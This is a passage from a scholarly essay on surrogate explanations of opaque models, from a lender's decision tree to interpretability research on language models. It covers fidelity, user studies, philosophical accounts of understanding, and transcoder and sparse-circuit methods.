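The three physicians who examined the diabetes tree had more success at catching a fault. When Bastani and colleagues first described the forest's purpose and data, the physicians found the approach reasonable. They objected only after seeing the tree, with its odd question about nail infections. Unlike the people pricing apartments one at a time, they were looking at a whole model in a field they knew well. With only three experts and no comparison group, this result does not establish how often people would catch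 such a fault.

### Predicting the opaque model itself

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict the opaque model's outputs and marked their answers against what that model actually produced. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics and collected more than 2,100 answers. The opaque models were neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year.

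Students first studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. Next they saw the same 16 examples with explanations, and predicted the new cases again. In a second kind of test, they saw a case with its output and predicted what would happen if someone edited the case. Four features of this design prevent misleading scores:

- The test cases were not the cases that the explanations described, since an explanation often gives away the output for its own case.
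- The first round of predictions showed how well students could do from examples alone.
- The network was right about half of the test cases and wrong about the rest, so students could not succeed just by working out the true answer.
- Students had to answer every question, so an explanation that covered only a few cases gained no advantage.

The results were modest. LIME's local formulas raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 20). Students had averaged 71 per cent on this data before seeing any explanations. On film reviews, LIME's gain was one point, which could easily be chance. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy at predicting the effect of edits by about 10 points. This gain and LIME's on the income data were the only two significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons,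 and chance alone would be expected to produce about one.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but their ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped with edited cases. A combination of several methods got some of the best ratings without clearly improving students' predictions. So an applicant's statement that the lender's tree is clear is little evidence that she understands the tree, and even less that she understands the network.

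None of the five methods was a small global tree, so these results do not show how well the lender's tree would do.

### When a tree stops being simple

Páez leaves it to user studies to determine when a growing tree stops being a toy model. Räz thinks understanding declines gradually, so a sharp limit would be arbitrary, but experiments can show how quickly it declines. Slack and colleagues found that people made more mistakes with trees as the number of steps to an output increased. They counted each comparison and each look at an input as a step, so a path with five questions took 17 steps and one with ten questions took 32.

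This count applies to tracing a single case, so a tree can be simple enough for an applicant checking her own result but too large for a regulator, who would have to read every path. Whether a tree is manageable also depends on the user's training. The 31-node diabetes tree was manageable for machine-learning students, and all five users who tried Di Castro and Bertini's interactive trees were graduate students with long experience of machine learning. Even so, two of the five spent almost an hour exploring the credit-risk data.

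The lender can decide how large the tree should be by checking whether a larger one helps applicants predict the network. Adding a fourth question raised fidelity from 90 to 93 per cent. Suppose that applicants read the smaller tree correctly 95 per cent of the time but the larger one only 90 per cent. If their reading errors are unrelated to the tree's own errors, they predict the network correctly in 86 per cent of cases with the smaller tree and 84 per cent with the larger, so the fourth question makes the tree more faithful but less useful to them.

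### A test for the lender's tree

The lender should recruit people like its applicants, including some who have never had a loan, and randomly divide them into two groups. Both groups study the same 16 past applications with the network's decisions, and one group also gets the tree. Everyone then predicts the network's output for new applications and for slightly changed versions of them. The difference between the groups shows what the tree adds to the examples. Hase and Bansal compared the same students before and after they saw explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

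The group with the tree should keep it during the test, since real applicants would have it in front of them. The changed applications should reverse the network's decision about half the time, as in Slack and colleagues' experiment, so that participants can't score well by always answering "no change".

The first set of applications should contain equal numbers of approvals and refusals, so that always answering "approve" scores only 50 per cent. This also lowers the score that someone who reads the tree perfectly can expect. The tree matches 660 of the network's 700 approvals but 240 of its 300 refusals, so its fidelity on a balanced test is about 87 per cent. If the lender also balances the cases by whether the network's decision was right, it must recalculate this figure.

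The number of participants depends on how much their scores vary. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting, each group needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup>*σ*<sup>2</sup>/*δ*<sup>2</sup>

people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is 36 people per group for a 10-point difference and 142 for a 5-point one.

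A separate task should test whether people notice bad decisions. For example, both the network and the tree might refuse someone whose only large debt ends next month. Participants should first say what they would decide, because people in the apartment experiments corrected mistakes better after making their own estimates.

The lender should mark every prediction against both the tree and the network. If participants match the tree on only 75 per cent of the balanced cases, it should look for confusing wording or layout. If they match the tree on 95 per cent and the network on 83 per cent, reading the tree perfectly would raise their agreement with the network by only about four points, and any further improvement would require a more faithful tree.

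## Deciding what the surrogate explains

Participants who do well in the lender's test can use the tree to predict the network's decisions. They may still be wrong about why the network makes those decisions, and they may have learned nothing about why borrowers fail to repay.

### Three claims from one branch

The tree outputs "refuse" for applicants who have missed a payment and have no savings. A reader could draw three conclusions from this branch, and each needs different evidence.

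| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The network will refuse an applicant like this | Counts of past cases (the network refused 141 of 150) |
| The network refuses her because she lacks savings | Experiments on the network in which only savings change |
| Borrowers like her default because they lack savings | Experiments on borrowers, or causal studies of them |

The counts support the prediction but do not show why the network made its decisions. If the analyst raised only the savings of those 141 people, the network might approve 120 of them or only five, and the number of original refusals does not show which. A surrogate has predictive adequacy if it is good enough for predicting the output. It has explanatory adequacy if it is also good enough for explaining why the output occurs and what would change it.

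If the network approves 120, it uses savings, but that doesn't show that savings help people repay. Suppose the lender has records of 2,000 borrowers who had missed a payment, half of them with savings, and repayment actually depends on steady work. Whether or not they have savings, 5 per cent of people with steady work default, compared with 35 per cent of people with irregular work. If 800 of the 1,000 savers have steady work but only 200 of the 1,000 non-savers do, then 110 savers and 290 non-savers default. A network with no information about work could therefore lower the default rate among the people it approves by refusing those without savings. But if the lender gave every non-saver enough money for six months of instalments, 290 of them would still default.

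In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez also distinguishes the causes of a prediction from the causes of an event in the world. A researcher can find out which inputs caused a prediction even if those inputs have no causal connection with the predicted event.

Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, describes a related confusion in statistical modelling. She warns that researchers in many fields assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. As the textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) summarises her account, an explanatory modeller starts with causal hypotheses about theoretical constructs, turns them into statistical hypotheses about measurable quantities, and converts the results back into conclusions about the constructs. A predictive modeller applies a model to data to predict new observations.

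The lender's engineers built the network only to predict repayments, and the analyst then built the tree only to predict the network's outputs. Neither stated a causal hypothesis about borrowers, so the tree's fidelity cannot confirm one. Readers of a surrogate are liable to mistake predictive success for explanation, which is the reverse of the mistake Shmueli describes.

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, list seven questions that a curious person might ask about a spam filter, including how the filter distinguishes spam from other email and how spam actually differs from other email. They conclude that current explanation algorithms answer only the question of how the filter distinguishes them, by representing the filter as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret.

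Renftle and colleagues even rule out the question of why the filter classified a particular message as spam, because a proper answer would have to explain how its makers chose the training data and the type of model. The lender doesn't need to be that strict, because an applicant who asks why the network refused her usually wants to know which facts about her mattered. Experiments on the network can show her that without a history of its training.

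### Whether understanding requires truth

Páez holds that surrogates give people understanding, although nearly every surrogate small enough to follow is false in places. Philosophers disagree about whether something false can give understanding, and those who deny it call understanding "factive".

Kareem Khalifa, one of the factivists, equates understanding with knowledge of explanations, and nobody can know something false. Factivists usually argue that if false accounts could explain, then Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun circles the Earth, would count as a genuine explanation of the sky. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) describes Jonathan Kvanvig as a moderate factivist, who requires the central claims to be true but tolerates some falsehood in peripheral ones. Páez also reports that Kvanvig thinks idealised models offer understanding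 only "in an honorific sense".

Elgin calls idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they let people discern facts they otherwise could not. Angela Potochnik also thinks that the falsehood itself is useful. In her view, a model and its target often need to share only the functions that matter to the model's user, and Páez applies this view to surrogates.

Páez argues for giving up truth partly because he thinks true explanations of a deep network's predictions are unattainable. He argues that nobody has direct access to the network's hidden layers, so nobody can verify the numbers in them. That is wrong about the lender's network, whose engineers can print out every number. His better argument is that those numbers are hard to connect with the original inputs, so a true list of several million weights would not help an applicant.

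Páez's own test of understanding, the ability to draw correct what-if conclusions, still requires truth. He takes the test from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who are factivists, but objects that many what-if statements in science cannot be verified. Those about a trained network can be, because the analyst can change an application and run it again. If an applicant concludes from the tree that more savings would get her approved, the analyst can check whether she is right about the network. The lender can therefore accept a false diagram and still require that the conclusions people draw from it be true.

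Knowing the tree's fidelity makes much of the dispute unnecessary. The "refuse" branch is literally false, but Khalifa and Kvanvig have no reason to object to the statement that the network refused 141 of 150 such people. Elgin could add that people would never have noticed the pattern without the false diagram. Both sides can therefore accept that the tree helps people understand what the network outputs. However, the number of refusals does not explain why the network refused these people, and a tree with higher fidelity would not explain it either.

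The tree offers a weaker kind of explanation for the reasons. A how-possibly explanation describes how something could come about, and a how-actually explanation describes how it does. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) illustrates the difference with Schelling's checkerboard. If the counters stand for households and the empty squares for vacant homes, the model explains how individual preferences alone could segregate a city. To explain why a real city is segregated, a researcher also needs evidence that people there move because of those preferences. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

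The lender's tree begins as a how-possibly explanation of the network, because it shows that a system using only missed payments, savings and debts could produce about 90 per cent of the network's decisions. Each branch becomes part of a how-actually explanation once experiments confirm that changing the input it uses changes the network's output. The analyst can run these experiments in an afternoon, whereas Clark's survey evidence on Schelling's model came 20 years after the model.

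### Understanding the network as a whole

Páez thinks surrogates provide objectual understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a whole relate to each other. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Stephen Grimm, who describes understanding the New York subway as a kind of know-how. A passenger who has it can work out a route around a closed station, even if she doesn't know why her train is late. A decision tree is a diagram, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski says a map or diagram can convey this kind of understanding in place of a list of statements.

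In Páez's account, someone has objectual understanding of an opaque model if she grasps how the model maps inputs to outputs and can use common sense or expert theory to connect the inputs, the outputs and the mapping with things she recognises in the world.

Connecting the model with the world can help or mislead, depending on what the reader already believes. A physician who examined the diabetes tree knew that nail infections have no known relationship with diabetes risk. An applicant who sees that savings lead to "approve" will find this natural whether or not the network uses savings, because people generally think savers are careful with money.

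Páez also argues that local explanations presuppose objectual understanding. Someone who changes one input at a time learns separate correlations and cannot tell whether they hold for other cases. A tree supplies the general rules, so each path through it is a what-if case.

In support of global methods, Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people received advice from an automated system. Those who saw only counterfactual explanations were no better than people who saw no explanations at identifying the factor behind the advice or predicting the advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice. The result counts against counterfactual explanations on their own, but it is weak support for rules, because someone who understands the whole system should be able to predict its advice in new cases. Páez also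 cites a study by Lim and colleagues, in which decision rules from trees produced better understanding than counterfactual explanations did.

Local explanations need not presuppose a global one. In the earlier example, among people who had missed a payment, the network ignored savings and approved only homeowners. An applicant in that group who had never seen the tree could learn that higher savings do not help by rerunning her own application with them, while one who had mastered the tree would expect them to help. The tree determines an answer to every what-if question, but that answer describes the tree's behavior, which may differ from the network's.

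The second applicant doesn't know whether the result holds for other people. Páez accepts that developers can work towards a general hypothesis by collecting many local results, though he thinks a global explanation is more systematic. In practice the two kinds of explanation support each other, because developers can use the tree to choose which experiments to run and the results to judge which branches to believe.

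### From the network to the world

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that we can't infer from the tree why people repay, however accurately the lender's network predicts repayment and however closely the tree matches the network.

Let *w* be the true relation between inputs and outcomes in the world, *f* the opaque model and *g* the explanation of it. Reliability is how well *f*'s outputs match the outcomes of *w*, and faithfulness is how well *g* matches *f*. Neither uses information about how *w* produces its outcomes, so a claim about the structure of *w*, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, needs a premise from another source.

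They support this with three cases, each harder to detect than the one before. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a viral infection in chest X-rays. Maps of the influential parts of each image correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. New data exposed the problem, but the maps alone could not, because they highlighted markers and lung tissue in the same way.

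A network can also rely on a misleading clue that predicts the right answer in all the available data. Suppose sick patients are always X-rayed in one position and healthy patients in another. A network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease would then give the same output for every available patient, so collecting more of the same data wouldn't distinguish them. An X-ray of a sick patient in the position used for healthy patients would, but someone has to suspect the problem and create that case deliberately.

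In the last case, two models match the world on every input, but only one works the way the world does. A programming example that Sullivan uses for another purpose shows how this can happen. Two programs calculate 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and output 5,040. One keeps a running product, while the other counts down to 1 before multiplying anything and then works back up. A scientist with a perfect model and a perfect explanation of it could not tell whether she had the equivalent of the right program, so a correct belief about the mechanism would be luck.

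This last case shows that behaviour does not determine mechanism. It is less convincing about counterfactual claims, which Oh and Jin also count as structure. If a model matched the world even for patients whose condition someone had deliberately altered, it would correctly predict the effects of those alterations whatever its internal steps, and that might be all a patient needs. But nobody could establish such a match without experiments on patients, which are the kind of outside evidence that Oh and Jin require.

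They also consider building in causal assumptions that allow only models with the right organisation. An explanation might then describe the world's real structure, but only because the modeller had put that structure into the model.

Oh and Jin conclude that reliability and faithfulness cannot by themselves support how-actually claims. These properties can support how-possibly claims, understood as hypotheses worth investigating, but only if existing theory, evidence from better-understood systems or a feasible test separates a serious hypothesis from an accident of the data.

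Sullivan asks for outside evidence too, but she is more optimistic about what opaque models can do once scientists have it. She compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

- A network that recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low, and the network can help explain why a doctor should take a biopsy.
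- A network called deep patient, which researchers trained on the records of about 700,000 people and tested on 78 medical problems. It had unexpected trouble predicting diabetes without complications. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so that having had the test told the network little. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
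- A network that guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. With five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91 per cent of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used were matters of grooming and photographic convention, and other evidence contradicts the theory.

The three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they explain, so Sullivan concludes that opacity is not the main obstacle to understanding the world with them. If she is right, a transparent surrogate removes a lesser obstacle. It could make the lender's network much easier to follow without showing why people default. The surrogate could still help indirectly by revealing that the network relied on a poor proxy, as image maps have done for other networks.

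Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, goes further and proposes that machine-learning models used in science themselves function as toy models. They refer to real phenomena and idealise them heavily. The simplest networks, for example, treat all their inputs as causally independent, and the skin-cancer network needs every photograph to be 299 by 299 pixels. These models are far from simple, as Sullivan acknowledges, so they do not meet Reutlinger and colleagues' definition of a toy model, which she starts from. But scientists use them much as they use toy models, mostly to find out what is possible.

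On this proposal, a small surrogate of a scientific network is a toy model of something that itself functions as a toy model. The lender's network is a practical tool, but someone who wanted to learn about borrowers from its tree would also have to take two steps of interpretation, from the tree to the network and then from the network to borrowers. With Nguyen's approach, the claim gets weaker at each step. "Refuse" for everyone in a branch becomes "the network refuses more than nine in ten of them", and then "people like this are liable to default". The last claim still needs evidence from borrowers.

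### The diabetes tree as health advice

Páez claims that patients benefit most from the diabetes tree, because they can use it to make significant changes to their lifestyles. He points out that the combination of lower cholesterol and less smoking affects whether the forest classifies a patient as high or low risk. That is a claim about the forest's output, but patients want to avoid diabetes, and a better classification doesn't help them if their health stays the same.

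The forest predicts diabetes poorly. Its F1 score is 0.24, so either at most 24 per cent of the patients it flagged had diabetes, or it flagged at most 24 per cent of those who did. A patient's move from "high risk" to "low risk" is therefore little evidence that they are less likely to have diabetes.

A more accurate forest would not solve the problem, because the tree's splits would still be correlations. When Bastani and colleagues checked answers about the effect of giving up smoking, they calculated

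E[*f*(*x*) | *C*, do(*C*′)] − E[*f*(*x*) | *C*],

where *f* is the forest, *C* describes a group such as smokers over 40, and do(*C*′) means changing their records to "non-smoker". A negative result means that the forest's average risk score falls. Nothing in the formula measures what happens to anyone who gives up smoking.

Giving up smoking is still good advice, but the reason comes from outside the tree. The user study's question about smoking began by telling participants that smoking is known to increase the risk of diabetes. Without such knowledge, a patient over 50 with high cholesterol could read the same tree as advice to catch a fungal nail infection, since that diagnosis also leads to "low risk" and the diagram presents both splits in the same way.

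The odd pattern is also easy to miss without a tree. Abdominal pain had almost no correlation with high risk across all patients (0.008), but the correlation was −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. The physician Bastani and colleagues interviewed attributed the pattern to recent doctor visits, not to the diagnoses themselves.

The researchers' later check of doctor visits supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who see a doctor may also take better care of themselves in other ways. This case illustrates the use of a surrogate that Sullivan and Oh and Jin would allow. The tree revealed a pattern, an expert proposed a cause, and the researchers tested the proposal on other data, none of which a patient with only the diagram could have done.

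Páez concedes that surrogates do not contain the missing causal information and describes them as a first step towards it. Elsewhere, Páez suggests that a surrogate need only be "causal enough" for its purpose, and that more spurious correlations are acceptable in some uses outside science. Someone who only wants to predict the forest's label can tolerate them, but a patient about to change her medication or diet cannot, because she would be acting on the correlation.

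Advice to a refused loan applicant is different because she wants to change the decision itself. Researchers call an action that would reverse an unfavourable automated decision "recourse". The applicant needs to know how the network responds to its inputs and how her actions would change those inputs, but not why borrowers default. Karimi and colleagues, whom Páez quotes, show that the smallest change in the inputs that reverses a decision often does not correspond to the best action, or even a feasible one, because it is calculated without regard to causal relations in the world.

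Suppose an applicant with no missed payments earns £2,000 a month and pays £900 of it towards her debts, which is 45 per cent. According to the tree, an income of £2,250 would be enough, because it would bring the share down to 40 per cent. She finds a new job at that salary, which resets her years in her current job to zero. If the network relies on years in current job for people like her, it may refuse her again. The tree can't predict this refusal because it leaves out that variable.

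Karimi and colleagues admit that the full causal model is rarely known, and Páez takes this as a reason to use simpler surrogates. But a surrogate built only to match the network's outputs contains no information about how a new job affects the rest of an application. The lender can learn some of this by recording what happens to people who follow its advice and reapply. If 94 out of 100 are still refused, as in the example of the renters who saved, the lender should stop giving that advice, however well the tree matches the network overall.

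## Applying the conditions to language models

Suppose the lender starts accepting letters from applicants and uses a large language model to output "approve" or "refuse". Such a model is a neural network that computes, for any text, the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Loan officers recognise every word in a letter, as Páez's restriction to recognisable inputs requires, but a word has no fixed effect on the output, since "savings" may appear in a sentence about having none. An analyst could still read the letters, record whether each applicant has savings, and fit a small decision tree to the records. That might work for loan decisions, but the same model can also write code and answer history questions, and nobody has a list of recognisable facts that covers everything it does.

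Researchers therefore look for quantities inside the model that correspond to familiar ideas, and build simpler descriptions from them. This makes both of Páez's conditions harder to check. Fidelity could mean that the surrogate and the original model give the highest probability to the same token, give similar probabilities to all tokens, or have similar internal numbers. Understanding depends on the names researchers give the internal quantities, so a reader can misunderstand the model by misreading the description or by trusting an inaccurate name.

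In this research, "simple model" can mean a tiny network that demonstrates a phenomenon, a more readable replacement for parts of a particular model, or a small model that researchers train to be readable from the start.

### A tiny network that demonstrates superposition

Some neurons respond to unrelated things. In one image model, for example, the same neuron became active for pictures of cats' faces and for pictures of cars seen from the front. One explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that very small networks can do this. One network squeezed five inputs into two numbers and then tried to recover all five:

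*x*′ = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*Wx* + *b*).

Here *W* turns the five inputs into two numbers, *W*<sup>T</sup> turns those back into five, *b* adds a fixed adjustment to each, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The trained network kept only the two most important inputs when the inputs were seldom zero. When each input was zero 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, representing each as an arrow pointing to a different corner of a regular pentagon.

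Suppose each arrow has a squared length of 1.447 and each adjustment is −0.447. If only the first input is 1, the result is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The overlap between neighbouring arrows is 1.447 × cos 72°, or 0.447, which the adjustment cancels. If the first and third inputs are both 1, the result is 0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0, which is wrong for the first three inputs. But when each input is zero 90 per cent of the time, two or more are non-zero in only about 8 per cent of cases, so such errors are uncommon.

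These networks are toy models by Reutlinger and colleagues' definition, because they are extremely simple and heavily idealised, and they model a phenomenon that might occur in large networks. They don't have to match the outputs of any particular language model, so they are not surrogates and Páez's fidelity condition does not apply. Like the checkerboard, they offer a how-possibly explanation, and researchers need separate evidence that real networks work the same way.

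Some of that evidence is now in doubt. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reinterprets an image-model circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 and that became the standard example of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. Changing the same model's architecture, but not its size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. In preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting their positive and negative values separately. The figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single job. Even if Cammarata is right, the pentagon shows what a network can do, just as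 Schelling's counters would still separate if no real city had divided that way.

### Anthropic's replacement model

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) computes new quantities at each position. Both add their results to a vector (a list of numbers) kept for each position. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs with more readable parts and left attention unchanged.

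They built on transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had explored as a way to approximate an MLP with a wider layer in which only a few units are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues call these units features. In their cross-layer version, a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If *a*<sup>*k*</sup> lists the activity of the features at layer *k*, the reconstructed MLP output at layer *ℓ* is

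*ŷ*<sup>*ℓ*</sup> = Σ<sub>*k*≤*ℓ*</sub> *W*<sup>*k*→*ℓ*</sup>*a*<sup>*k*</sup>.

Training minimises the squared difference between the surrogate's output and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. This resembles the formula for choosing the lender's tree, which penalises questions instead. The largest version for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Researchers named features by looking at the texts that activated them and the tokens they promoted.

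With every MLP replaced, the 18-layer model's most probable next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts, which is far better than chance given a vocabulary of thousands of tokens. Leaving out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence made the test harder. But the test also left out the original's mistakes, so it didn't check whether the surrogate copies them, as a good one should. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

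Errors accumulate because each layer works on the output of earlier ones. If each of 17 replaced layers independently preserved the final token 96 per cent of the time, all 17 together would preserve it about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt they study. They record what the features miss at each layer and position, and add it back as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their original values. With these changes, the local model's outputs exactly match the original model's on that prompt.

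The error terms guarantee that match, so it is not evidence of fidelity. Similarly, the lender could make its tree match the network for any one applicant by adding a note that corrected the tree's answer. The local model lets researchers trace contributions. With the other parts frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Each contribution is the activity of its source multiplied by a weight, so researchers can draw the sources as points and the contributions as arrows.

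The full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the points but may still leave hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt about an acronym. In their figures, completeness is roughly the share of important influences that come from the remaining features rather than from error terms or pruned points.

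| Points left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then group similar features by hand to get a diagram with a few labelled boxes. For 36 + 59, the diagram for Haiku has one path for the last digit, where 6 + 9 leads to a number ending in 5, and other paths for the approximate size of the sum. These paths combine to produce 95.

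To test a diagram, researchers change a group of features in the original model. When they reversed the activity of the features for the 6 in 36, the model's output became 98, which kept the tens digit but ended in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the output was 91. The diagram correctly separated the last digit from the size of the sum, but it did not fully predict how the last digit would change.

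Across many pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the earlier feature off. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

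Freezing attention also leaves gaps. When Haiku had to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. When scrambled capitals disguised a request for malware, almost all the graph's points for the scrambled words were error terms. Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers also did worst on unfamiliar inputs.

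The whole replacement model has millions of features, too many for anyone to take in, so it is not a toy model. The hand-made diagrams are simple enough, and each has a concrete target, but Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output a diagram could produce alone. The diagrams leave out routine parts that the output needs, such as features for recognising a maths problem. Páez's fidelity condition therefore remains untested for the diagrams, which are the only part an outsider could easily read.

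There is also little evidence that people understand these surrogates. Ameisen and colleagues relied on their own judgement and on scores from language models. For addition, they could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found many mistakes in the names they had given features from example texts alone. For example, they had taken a feature for "6 + 9" to be one for any sum ending in 5. No such complete check exists for vaguer subjects, such as reasons for refusing a request.

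*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) identifies a problem with the method itself. In tests on a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step rules that gave the same output. Suppose A switches on B, and B switches on C. A transcoder might have A switch on both directly, and a reader would then wrongly expect C to stay on if someone switched off B. A longer post on the same work attributes this to widely used sparsity penalties, which make a graph easier to read but can reward the shorter, less faithful version. The post also reports preliminary signs of similar discrepancies in real language models.

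High fidelity does not make a surrogate's parts interpretable. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (2026), a study of networks that process sound, reports transcoders that explained up to 99.8 per cent of the variation in the next layer. Across the networks, however, the share of variation explained had a correlation of only 0.123 with how far features kept to a single meaning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several common methods can give plausible explanations even of networks with random, untrained weights. A sensible control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy yields an equally convincing diagram, the original diagram is weak evidence about the trained model.

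### Whether a successful intervention can mislead

Much of the evidence for these diagrams comes from interventions, but an intervention can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this happens when researchers change a combination of neurons instead of a single one, and called the result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024).

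Both sides use a network that copies its input *x* through three hidden units. The first and third units equal *x*, the second is always 0, and the output is

0 × *H*<sub>1</sub> + 2 × *H*<sub>2</sub> + 1 × *H*<sub>3</sub> = *x*.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, so the units are (1, 0, 1), and wants to insert the value from a run on 5. Replacing the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. She could instead transfer the value along a direction that combines the first two units equally. That gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. From the output alone, she might conclude that the first two units carry the signal, even though the first has no effect on the output and the second is never active in an ordinary run.

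To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues discard the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and check whether the intervention still works. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine. The output is then 1.8 instead of 5, so only a fifth of the effect remains and this direction fails the test too. Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2, an early language model, unconvincing. The interventions on its MLP layers produced the predicted answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time, although GPT-2 itself did the task with 91.6 per cent accuracy. In their view, the supposed illusions reflect how networks spread information over many units.

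Wu and colleagues show that the test is unreliable, but the original concern still holds, because a correct output after an intervention does not establish that the network uses the same route in ordinary runs. Accepting only interventions that produce naturally occurring states would not help here. The first and third units are always equal in an ordinary run, so neither (1, 0, 5) nor (3, 2, 1) can occur naturally. A better check is to hold the second unit at its usual value of 0 and repeat both interventions. Replacing the third unit still gives 5, but intervening on the combined direction now gives 1.

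### OpenAI's sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the need for a surrogate. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

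The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions, such as closing text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of units that could perform it with every other unit fixed at its average value. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right completion. At any given loss, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary dense model of similar ability. Removing only the circuit's units from the full model severely damaged its performance.

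The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, and that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit closes nested lists. It gives each opening bracket a signal, averages the signals over all the preceding text, and closes two lists instead of one if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on longer lists because extra text dilutes the average. For example, two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average 0.05. The full model did fail on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

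A reader who can foresee such a failure passes the kind of what-if test that Páez wants, but the readers here were the researchers who had found the circuit. They chose three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent roughly a day on each. A proper test would be to show the bracket circuit to programmers who had not worked on it and ask them which lists the model would close wrongly.

The fidelity condition is also only partly met. The pruning target measures a form of task accuracy, so it does not show how often the circuit and the full model give the same answer. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the model's real computations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging about the models themselves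 and reports that a substantial share of their non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

A whole sparse transformer is too large to be a toy model, and it is not a surrogate because it does not imitate another model. The quotation-mark circuit is closer to being a toy model than anything from the replacement model. It is small enough to draw completely, strongly simplifies its target, and does its one task almost perfectly. But its target is one behavior of a small sparse model, so we can learn little from it about how a commercial model works.

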